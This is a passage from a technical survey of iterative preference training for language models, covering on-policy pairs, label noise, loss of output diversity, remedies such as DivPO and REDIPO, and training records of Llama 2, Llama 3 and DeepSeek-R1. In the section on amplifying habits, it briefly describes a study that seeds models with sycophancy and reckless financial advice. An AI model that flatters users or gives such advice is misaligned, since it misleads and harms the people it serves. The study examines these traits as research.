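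Fresh pairs also compare answers that the policy is now likely to give, whereas older pairs may teach it to avoid mistakes it has stopped making, which achieves little. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a version of this advantage for a simplified class of policies with Bradley-Terry preferences. If each round has enough data, the update brings the policy closer to its target, and samples from the updated policy cover the target's answers better. The next round's comparisons are therefore more informative, and the loop converges faster than any method that can only use samples from the first policy.

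Sun and colleagues took a Zephyr model already trained for one round on existing pairs and gave it a second round on one of three datasets. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 20.8% to 33.3% with pairs of its own answers, to 29.3% with pairs of Llama-3's answers, and to 23.8% with the existing pairs again. Both sets of new pairs also beat the existing pairs on raw win rate, but their raw win rates were almost identical to each other, so the advantage of Zephyr's own answers over Llama-3's depends on the length correction.

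A judge fitted to the policy's current answers can also help, as Wolf and colleagues found in their simulations. DICE's implicit reward is closely tied to the policy by construction. Chen and colleagues found that it agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons and 65.6% for one trained on about nine times as many. The test covers only one model in its first round, and GPT-4o's labels are only a substitute for people's.

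*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) refitted the judge in every round of a loop that didn't use ranked pairs. In each round, a language model negotiated with another, a new judge learned from the logged conversations to predict how well each message would work, and the negotiator then trained against that judge. The negotiator improved over several of the four rounds in most of the six games. The experiment didn't include a version with a fixed judge, so it doesn't show how much the refitting contributed. In two games, more than 95% of conversations ended in a deal after the first round of training. Further gains there had to come from better terms or quicker deals, and progress could stall.

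### Why later pairs get worse

As a policy improves, its bad answers become rarer, and the chosen and rejected answers become more alike. If the eight scores in the eggs-and-rice example were half as far apart, only 2 pairs would pass the 1.73-point threshold, down from 12. Pairing the best answer with the worst would still give one pair, but with half the gap. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so the training signal shrinks as they converge. In the grid from Xiao and colleagues, pairing the highest-scoring answer with one at μ + 2σ gave by far the worst result in its column, and the training loss barely changed.

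A developer can widen the gap by drawing more answers, but the number needed rises steeply. If scores are normally distributed and their spread halves, restoring the original gap takes about 270 answers instead of eight.

The judge's errors also matter more when the answers are close in quality. The table continues the West-of-N example. The judge's random errors stay the same size while the real differences between answers shrink.

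| Spread of true quality, relative to the judge's errors | Random pairs in the right order | Best against worst of eight in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 96% |
| Half | 65% | 83% |
| A quarter | 58% | 69% |

An unchanged judge can therefore be reliable enough for the first round but too unreliable for the third.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how wrong labels affect successive rounds of DPO. They ran three rounds on Llama-3.2-3B, labelled fresh pairs with a large reward model, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a share of them. They then used GPT-4.1-nano to compare each policy with the model before preference training.

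| Labels swapped | Win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With no swaps, the policy improved in round three, but by less than in round two. With 10% or 30% of pairs swapped, it improved in round two and then got worse. A constant error rate therefore did more harm in later rounds.

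Exact retraining doesn't predict that reversal. If 10% of labels are swapped at random, the better answer's average lead over an even split shrinks by a fifth, but the labels still favour it on average, so repeated rounds should too, only more slowly. A real network is trained on a single label for each pair and can partly memorise the wrong ones. Fu and Xue add that the damaged policy becomes the next round's reference model, which carries the errors forward.

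### Merging past models into the reference

Their remedy is to build the reference model from the whole history of the loop. If θ⁽ᵗ⁾ stands for the weights of the policy after round t, the next reference has weights

$$\theta^* = \sum_t a_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t a_t = 1$$

A short training run sets the shares a_t so that the merged model separates chosen from rejected answers well. An entropy bonus keeps the shares spread out. When Fu and Xue removed the bonus, a single past model received nearly all the weight, and the final win rate over the starting model fell from 68.4% to 63.0%.

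With 10% of labels swapped, plain iterated DPO's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three. The round-three win rate was 31.6% with an equal average of past models as the reference and 38.8% with the learned mixture.

A merged reference lags behind the policy, somewhat like the partly fixed references in the theory of repeated preference training, so it plausibly limits drift. But merging also raised the third-round win rate over the starting model from 63.9% to 70.8% when no labels were swapped, so protection from bad labels can't fully explain its benefit. Averaging weights may simply produce a better reference, as it produced better policies for Lin and colleagues.

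A simpler, single-round method, rDPO, corrects the DPO loss for a known rate of swapped labels. It reached 65.9% in the same comparison, against 63.7% for equal averaging and 68.4% for the learned mixture. When half or more of the labels were swapped, merging no longer produced steady gains. These results all come from one small model.

### When a model's own answers are the wrong data

Fresh on-policy pairs are not always the best choice. Sun and colleagues trained three models either on pairs of their own answers or on existing pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many different models. PairRM labelled both sets, so they reflected the same preferences. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

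| Model | Start | Existing pairs | Own answers | How often own answers beat existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B (before DPO) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from the existing pairs. Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse.

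Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy rarely produces good answers and needs varied data to learn what the judge likes. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already produces decent answers and benefits most from high-quality ones. To tell which stage a policy is in, they have the judge compare its answers with the existing ones, as in the last column. Above 50%, they recommend the policy's own answers. (Their written formula has the two counts the wrong way round, but the procedure and the results fit this reading.)

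Sun and colleagues applied the test to five models trained with DPO, each at the start and after one round on either dataset, and it picked the better dataset in 14 of 15 cases. When they repeated the experiment on three of the models with SLiC-HF, another way of training on pairs, the test was right in eight of nine cases. In a third of the 24 cases, though, the two datasets gave results less than a point apart.

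A good prediction is not by itself evidence for two stages, because the test only measures whose answers the judge prefers. It may be enough to train on whichever answers are better, though one experiment by Sun and colleagues counts against this simpler rule. Llama-3's answers were better than the existing ones but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr gained 12.7 points from the existing pairs and only 5.4 from Llama-3's answers. As the two-stage account predicts, the order reversed after a round on the existing pairs, when repeating them added 3.0 points and training on Llama-3's answers added 8.6.

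The datasets differ in more than variety, however. UltraFeedback's answers come from models of very different strength, so the gap between chosen and rejected answers is probably larger too. Zephyr's answers also more than doubled in length after the first round on UltraFeedback, and the length correction may not fully remove the effect of that increase. The account is plausible, but Zephyr is the only one of the five models that moved from one stage to the other.

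Two of the predictions failed. After one round of training on its own answers, Zephyr's new answers beat the existing ones 58% of the time, but training next on the existing pairs improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for its own answers. With a correction for length, its answers won only 46% of the time, which would have given the right prediction. In the other case, Llama-3 trained with SLiC-HF on the existing pairs and then on its own answers, and its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% in the second round. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training method was responsible, since DPO caused no such drop, but they did not investigate further. A length-corrected comparison before each round takes little compute and would probably improve the choice of data in many loops, but it would not predict a collapse like Llama-3's.

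## Experiments on how outputs narrow and how to prevent it

A model can keep winning comparisons while its answers become more alike, so most of the experiments below sample many answers to each prompt. They can show whether variety fell in a particular set-up and, where researchers changed one factor at a time, what made it fall. Most use a single training run per setting and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they can't show how much the outputs of the largest commercial models have narrowed.

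*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) was an early study comparing supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the study found that reinforcement learning with PPO made summaries less varied, both for one text and across texts, by several measures of wording and meaning. It found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction following. Later papers often cite only the summarisation result.

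### Rising accuracy, falling variety

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, tracked the variety of model outputs after each round of iterative training. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programs. The first round trained each model on the reference solutions. In each of four further rounds, the latest model wrote 50 answers per training problem, these were checked against an answer key, and training continued from the latest weights. One version of the loop trained the model to imitate the correct answers, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a third alternated between the two.

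Accuracy with a single answer rose in every loop, then levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral went from 61.8% after the first round to a best of 68.9% with imitation, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with alternation. Over the same rounds, its answers became less varied in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in the equations they used. Wu and colleagues call this combination of higher accuracy and lower variety *self-improvement reversal*. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than imitation.

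The correct answers themselves also became less varied. In the imitation loop, exact retraining would have preserved their variety, so the loss there must come from finite samples or the training procedure.

Performance on other problems also suffered, though less clearly. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on harder algebra problems. It did worse after both loops that included imitation, but better after DPO alone. They argue that DPO's gain came from easy problems "at the expense of solving more complex ones". Their evidence is a growing gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, measured as a share of accuracy on the easiest. This relative gap can grow even when both levels improve. If accuracy rises from 30% to 40% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the gap widens from 67% to 70%.

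### New abilities or better odds

Wu and colleagues also tested whether later rounds had taught Mistral to solve harder problems. They took the test problems that a later model solved with its single preferred answer but the first-round model did not, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the loop had mostly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce.

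The conclusion is plausible, but solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts is an easy test to pass. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of doing so, and someone who asks only once would notice a rise from 5% to near certainty. The common-sense questions offer five options, so even 16 random guesses would include the right one 97% of the time. The test also doesn't show whether later models had lost the ability to solve problems that the first could sometimes solve.

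Yue and colleagues asked that second question about reinforcement learning with a checker in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They reported that trained models score higher than their base models at pass@1 but lower at pass@k when k is large, and argued that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The paper started a dispute about how to interpret pass@k at large k.

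In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with GRPO on four tasks and measured the average score of the best of k answers, which is like pass@k with partial credit.

| Task | Before GRPO, best of 3 | After GRPO, best of 3 | Before GRPO, best of 30 | After GRPO, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with items to collect | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
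| Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Chains of five clues (EUREQA) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Function calls (ToolRL) | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

On the mazes, the trained model's routes all earned nearly the same rewards, so extra attempts didn't help, and the original model overtook it by the fifth attempt. On the other three tasks, the original model was still well behind after 30 attempts. The model trained with Singh and colleagues' loop also outperformed the base model at every k they tested. The reversal that Yue and colleagues describe therefore occurs on some tasks, but it isn't a general consequence of training on answers that pass a check.

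The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. At large k, a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts counts as much as one that appears every time. The rare answer is almost useless to a user who asks once, but it matters more to a developer planning another round of training, because the judge can only reward answers that appear among the samples.

### Whether loops amplify a model's habits

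Narrowing across prompts can happen when one habit spreads to every answer. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether models strengthen their habits by training on their own text. They first trained a model on a few examples of one of seven traits:

- a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss")
- superstitious optimism ("lucky")
- sycophancy
- hopelessness
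- contempt for human nature
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares
- misalignment, for example reckless financial advice

This seeded model then wrote the training data for the next model, and so on for several cycles. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or any later one was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

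Two of the three loops used imitation with no ranking, and each cycle restarted from the original weights. One loop trained on answers to personal dilemmas and the other on free-form documents. Traits mostly faded or held steady, and they grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 document runs. The bliss trait stayed at about the same level with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in one set of runs it lasted at least 20 cycles.

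The exceptions in the dilemma loop did not reproduce reliably. The lucky trait grew when Roe and colleagues used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. They repeated one run of the lucky trait ten times from the same seeded model, changing only the random numbers, and the trait never grew that way again. Sycophancy grew as it had originally in five of ten repeats. When they also retrained the seeded model, no repeat reproduced the original increase.

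Random drift probably explains much of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share among 30 sampled answers has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points among 1,000. Small samples can therefore push a trait up by chance, and the criterion counts any run that crosses the threshold in a single late cycle. Drift doesn't explain all of it, since sycophancy grew again in half the repeats and one amplified document run grew again under several other batch sizes and learning rates. Amplification in these loops also tended to ruin the text, and one model ended up replying almost entirely in emojis.

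The third loop used DPO on four of the traits, with chosen answers from the latest model and rejected answers from the original one. Amplification was common across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous weights, and some runs ended with an extreme form of the trait. Amplification mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original weights. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and in that case the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

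The DPO objective by itself doesn't predict this difference. If π₀ is the original model, exact training would give

$$\text{continuing: } \pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\Big(\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_0}\Big)^{1/\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{restarting: } \pi_t \propto \pi_0\Big(\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_0}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, continuing multiplies the shift in log-odds since the original model by 11 in each cycle, and restarting multiplies it by 10. These factors are nearly equal, so restarting must have helped because real training stops far short of the optimum. Each run moves the model a limited distance, and restarting discards that movement instead of letting it accumulate. The exception fits this explanation, because more data and a constant learning rate allow a single run to move the model further. A developer who trains for much longer in each cycle may get less protection from restarting.

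The trait could also grow stronger without the outputs narrowing. In the DPO runs, as the lucky trait grew, the model at first spread its probability over more possible next words, expressing the trait in new ways. The spread shrank only in runs that lost coherence. In one DPO run that Roe and colleagues examined closely, average sentence length had collapsed by the fourth cycle, although the coherence score had fallen only a little.

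How much of this applies to ranked loops depends on the judge, and none of these loops had a judge that compared answers on their merits. The supervised loops, which resemble a judge that picks at random, show that copying alone seldom strengthens a trait, but a judge with even a slight preference for the trait would push toward it in every round. The DPO loop always marks the newer model's answer as better, as if users preferred each new release to the original, whereas an ordinary ranked loop compares two answers from the same model. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that a steady preference can compound when weights carry over from round to round. Restarting limited the damage here, as it did in the simulations with a retrained judge.

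### Too varied as well as too uniform

All of these studies compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead. They used the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's figure by the human one:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

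A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. Suppose that when people are asked about eggs and rice, they suggest the four kinds of answer 50, 30, 15 and 5% of the time. A model that suggests them 80, 15, 4 and 1% of the time has a ratio of 1.8. A model that suggests each kind 25% of the time has a ratio of 0.7, and its answers are too varied.

For the choice of the next word, the expected gap after fine-tuning on human data splits into three parts. Write p for the human distribution, q for the trained model's, and b for the average error across repeated training runs. Then

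$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\ge 0} + \underbrace{\lVert b \rVert^2}_{\ge 0} + 2\,p \cdot b$$

where Var(q) adds up the variances of all the word probabilities. Differences between training runs and the squared average error both push towards uniformity. The last term can go either way. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to what people usually say, as a barely trained network does, and it can outweigh the other two. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 tiny networks on an artificial language, starting from random weights. Those with the least data were too varied, and most of those with more data were too uniform.

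They then asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three models gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but a little fine-tuning on real responses raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

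On programming problems, the two Gemma models wrote more similar programs than people did, while the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four models towards the human level of variety. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from incorrect programs, because the human programs had passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

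These results show that fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's outputs. With enough data, the outputs become roughly as varied as the training data. In a loop, however, the training data are the policy's own top-ranked outputs, which lack variety, and a model that imitates them more accurately also reproduces this lack of variety more closely.

### When ranking improves and text falls apart

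Losses that compare answers can damage a model more than imitation, and the developer's usual checks may miss the damage. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four answers about driving situations. Their loss scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. After 504 steps, the model picked the best answer in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the fragment "textt" in almost every sample. The same training broke 14 of 17 base models, though some took up to six times as many steps.

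Li and colleagues traced the failure to one shift that training adds to the network's final internal state at every position, whichever answer it is processing. In four collapsing runs, this shift lowered the scores of both chosen and rejected answers by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the margin between them by less than 3. The loss depends only on the margin, so it does little to limit the shift. As the shift grows, it raises the probability of some tokens far more than others, until one of them becomes more likely than anything the model would normally write. When they added the learned shift to an untrained copy of the model, the copy collapsed too. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect on the collapsed model's token scores, the share of broken samples on 60 prompts fell from 100% to zero.

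Ordinary DPO did not collapse. Collapse seems to depend on how large the margin must be before the loss has almost no effect. A logistic loss reaches that point at a scaled margin of about 5. With scores averaged over tokens and a scale of 0.12, this takes a margin of 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, so with β = 0.1 and answers of 182 tokens it takes only 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, falls in between. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs, with win rates judged by a separate reward model.

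| Loss | Margin demanded per token (nats) | Training length | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per token | 42 | 1× | 99% | 25% |
| Average per token, with a reference model | 42 | 3× | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 1× | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 3× | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 1× | 3% | 68% |
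| DPO | 0.3 | 3× | 1% | 66% |

The second row shows that a reference model alone gives no protection. In the third row, SimPO's samples had already become much worse, but simple counts of repetition did not show this. Across 17 such runs, models that were better at ranking unseen answers tended to write text that the reward model preferred less often to the base model's (a rank correlation of −0.78).

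Li and colleagues prevented the collapse by keeping the shift from affecting part of the loss and penalising it directly. Four base models stayed usable when trained for up to three times the basic length. For three of them, the method lowered ranking accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

All these runs used fixed datasets, so they don't show what happens when a developer refreshes the preference pairs. Longer training is the closest substitute for extra rounds that continue from the latest weights, and it made SimPO much worse but barely changed DPO. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is not a safe reason to start another round unless someone also reads the model's outputs.

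### Choosing rare good answers

One remedy changes only the pairs that DPO learns from. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), or DivPO, splits the sampled answers into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, then pairs the most unusual answer in the first group with the most typical one in the second. Suppose four answers about eggs and rice are in the high-scoring group, with scores of 3.1, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.5. The first three suggest fried rice, and the last suggests an omelette. The usual rule would choose the answer that scores 3.1, but DivPO would choose the omelette, accepting a lower score to preserve a rarer answer.

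In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) tested DivPO against their own method, REDIPO. They argue that a policy that has already narrowed may no longer produce unusual good answers to choose from. REDIPO therefore also samples from the base model, the version before instruction training. The instruction-tuned model rewrites those answers in its own style, and filters remove unsafe or poor ones. REDIPO then pairs answers with similar reward scores and marks the one less like all the others as chosen. The table shows how many different answers each model gave in ten attempts at a prompt from NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests.

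| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After DivPO | After REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

DivPO added no variety to any of the three models. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on IFEval's formatting instructions from 74% to 60%, though the other two models improved slightly. These results come from one implementation, by researchers with a competing method, which used the model's own probability for an answer to measure how unusual it was.

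REDIPO's gains were large, but its losses on other tests varied by model. Llama's IFEval accuracy fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen's score on a conversation test fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10. OLMo's scores did not fall on either test, and all three models complied with fewer harmful requests. Most of the gain came from choosing pairs by difference. When Samuel and colleagues paired OLMo's filtered answers at random, the count fell from 7.4 to 5.8, close to its starting value.

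A third approach, DDPO, keeps the pairs and gives more weight to those whose chosen answer is unusual. On a separate set of writing prompts, Qwen gave 6.8 different answers when trained with DDPO and 5.9 when trained with REDIPO. But the model trained with DDPO had an IFEval accuracy of 57%, compared with 82% for REDIPO, and complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 8%. Variety is easy to increase if quality is allowed to fall, so a count of distinct answers means little without a measure of quality.

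### Separating entropy from the reference model

*Soft Preference Learning*, by Slocum and colleagues, carries out their proposal to weight the two parts of the KL penalty, entropy and closeness to the reference model, separately:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,H(\pi) - \beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{ref})$$

The second H is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the policy's answers. Setting α = β gives back the usual KL penalty. In general the best policy is

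$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha} \;\propto\; \pi_{DPO}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

so an α above β flattens the distribution that DPO would reach. It flattens the probabilities of whole answers, whereas a higher sampling temperature flattens one word at a time and soon produces nonsense. If DPO's policy gives the four kinds of answer 80, 15, 4 and 1%, setting α to twice β gives 57, 24, 13 and 6%. The effective number of kinds rises from 1.9 to 3.0. The cost is visible too, because lectures on the history of rice rise from 1% to 6%. The method flattens good and bad answers alike.

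Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on general preference data and tested it on mathematics with up to 128 attempts per problem. On the hardest GSM8K problems, their method solved 10% more than standard DPO at 128 attempts and 4% more than DPO with a higher temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, and more entropy lowered accuracy on a single attempt.

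They trained for one round only, but the formula shows what repetition would do. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference and the scores stay fixed, the log-odds between two answers with a reward gap Δ follow

$$\ell_{t+1} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\ell_t + \frac{\Delta}{\alpha}, \qquad \ell^* = \frac{\Delta}{\alpha-\beta} \quad \text{for } \alpha > \beta$$

With plain DPO, α equals β and the log-odds grow without limit. With a 60/40 split of preferences, β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, they level off where the majority's answer has a probability of 73%. Extra entropy could therefore stop a loop with a moving reference from collapsing onto one answer, at least if training is exact, but the starting model's influence would still fade.

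### Keeping several ways to succeed

For an agent that acts in steps, variety means having another route when the first one fails. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, start from a successful attempt, such as an online purchase, and return to a point in the middle. A much larger expert model proposes other actions from there and plays each one out to the end. Training then ranks successful branches above failed ones, as DPO does, but also sets target odds among the successes:

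$$q(j) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y_j \mid x)^{0.5}$$

If the reference model takes two successful branches 80% and 20% of the time, the target probabilities are 67% and 33%. The rarer branch becomes more likely, but remains less likely than the other.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two puzzle games and a simulated shop. Their main measure of variety is the number of different successful routes divided by the number of attempts. This measure rises when a model succeeds more often, even if its successes are no more varied, so the last column shows the measure divided by the success rate.

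| Model, average of three tasks | Success rate | Different successful routes per attempt | Per success (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 66% | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Direct diversity optimization | 76% | 0.40 | 0.53 |

By this adjusted figure, the method avoids most of the loss that DPO causes but doesn't make successes more varied than they were before. DPO can reach 0.39 routes per attempt at a high sampling temperature, with a success rate of 67%. Two adaptations of DivPO, trained on the same branches, reached only 0.32 and 0.33. In one of the games, Ko and colleagues also replaced an action midway through successful attempts. The model trained with their method recovered 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the DPO model.

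The method did not reduce average success, but it makes data collection more demanding. The expert had 122 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the model in training. With a 35-billion-parameter expert, the success rate in the same game fell from 92% to 87%. The environment must also allow an exact return to an earlier state. Games and simulated shops allow this, but an agent that has sent an email can't go back and try something else.

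### Training for varied rewards

A single score hides the fact that good answers can be good in different ways. Vector policy optimization keeps the parts of the score separate, for example one for each test that a program must pass. The model writes a set S of three answers in one go, so it can see the earlier ones and try something different. Training then rewards the whole set by

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y \in S}\; w \cdot r(x,y)\Big]$$

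where r lists the partial scores and w is a random weighting of them. Suppose that recipes earn separate scores for taste and price. One recipe scores 1 and 0, another 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.6 on both. With equal weights, the compromise wins, at 0.6 against 0.5. Under the set reward, copies of the compromise earn 0.6, while a set with both specialists earns at least 0.75.

On the four tasks where Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared models before and after GRPO, their method had a higher best-of-30 score than GRPO, including 0.59 to 0.43 on the mazes and 0.83 to 0.73 on MuSiQue. A simpler method that trains directly for the best of k answers under one fixed score came close on those two tasks (0.58 and 0.80) and matched it on function calls. On the mazes, both methods scored below the 0.71 that the original model reached in 30 attempts, so their method recovered only part of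 the performance lost in training.

The method is a form of online reinforcement learning, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did not try it in repeated offline rounds. A sample, rank and retrain loop could use the idea by keeping, for each prompt, the winner under each of several weightings instead of one overall winner.

The extra variety makes the first answer worse. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, GRPO did better with one attempt and fell behind only with more attempts. On function calls, GRPO still led with three answers, by 0.92 to 0.90. The approach also needs partial scores that rank answers differently. On UltraFeedback, where five scores from one reward model rose and fell almost together, it did no better than ordinary training on a single score, and sometimes worse.

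## Training records and measured diversity of released models

Most of the experiments so far used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Developers have run similar loops on much larger models, and some describe them in technical reports. These reports show which methods developers kept using, but most developers publish little and seldom compare models trained with and without a particular step. Outsiders can fill part of this gap by sampling answers from released models and measuring their diversity, whatever the developers have disclosed.

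### The five versions of Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained five successive versions of a chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. People compared pairs of answers in weekly batches, and the growing dataset allowed the team to train better reward models. For each version, the team sampled several answers to every prompt from the latest policy, kept the one that the best available reward model scored highest, and trained on the selected answers. The team used only this rejection-sampling fine-tuning up to the fourth version, then added PPO. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidate answers, and the team trained the smaller models on the answers selected from it.

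At first, each version learned only from the top samples of the version immediately before it. Version 3, trained this way on version 2's answers, was better overall, but the team noticed from reading its output that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, they added the top samples from all earlier ones. They report that this improved performance considerably and fixed the problem, but they give no figures for the improvement in rhyming.

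Touvron and colleagues treat the lost rhymes as a case of forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning new ones. But they also write that each new version started from the base model, so version 3 could not have overwritten a skill stored in version 2's weights. The loss more likely came from the training data. If few of version 2's winning answers were well-rhymed poems, version 3 had few examples of rhyme to learn from. Adding older winners would then help in the same way as pooling does in the theory. But the next version also used a reward model trained on newer comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the old samples.

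Touvron and colleagues also looked for the sampling temperature at which the best of several Llama 2 answers scored highest. After preference training, that temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 for 10 to 100 answers. The need for such a high temperature indirectly suggests that training had made the policy more concentrated. They advise readjusting the temperature as the rounds proceed.

To check for overoptimisation, the team also scored answers with a second reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, possibly because of the regular updates, they suggest. Other comparisons cast some doubt on the size of the gains, because the chat model's lead over ChatGPT shrank as the judge became less closely related to the one used in training, although the prompts also differed. By Meta's own reward models, the chat model beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from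 version 3 onwards. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version's lead was smaller, with a win rate of just over 60%. Human raters, on a separate set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called 31.5% a tie.

### Later loops and where they start

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3 and replaced PPO with DPO. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used a single round of rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. Its developers sampled solutions from the model that the first stage had produced, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. They then trained the original base model on this collection instead of continuing from the reinforcement learning model's weights.

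*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) tested the same idea on open-ended requests. With 10,000 examples, a model trained on samples from a version of itself that had undergone reinforcement learning scored 2.5 points higher on average than one trained on the standard answers. A model trained on 100,000 standard answers scored higher than both.

Two reports describe a similar step. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), from Tencent, applies it to a model that guides robots and other physical agents, and *MintAct* (2026) applies it to a model that operates phones, computers and websites.

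| Model | New samples | Reused material | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, later versions | Several answers per prompt from the latest version | Top samples from all earlier versions | Base model |
| Llama 3 | Usually 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the latest or best model | All earlier comparisons, for the reward model only | Pre-trained model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several answers per problem from the reinforcement-learned model | Part of an earlier model's supervised data | Pre-trained model |
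| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Four answers per question from the reinforcement-learned model | Existing questions and short answers | Pre-trained model |
| MintAct | One or four attempts per task from specialist models | Tasks from supervised training | Supervised model |

Tencent's developers write that they started again because continuing from the reinforcement-learned policy would carry over its "narrow end-of-RL distribution". Restarting solves only part of this problem, because the new model still learns from the narrowed policy's answers. The short answers they mixed in may have helped more. They ran the cycle once and found that sufficient.

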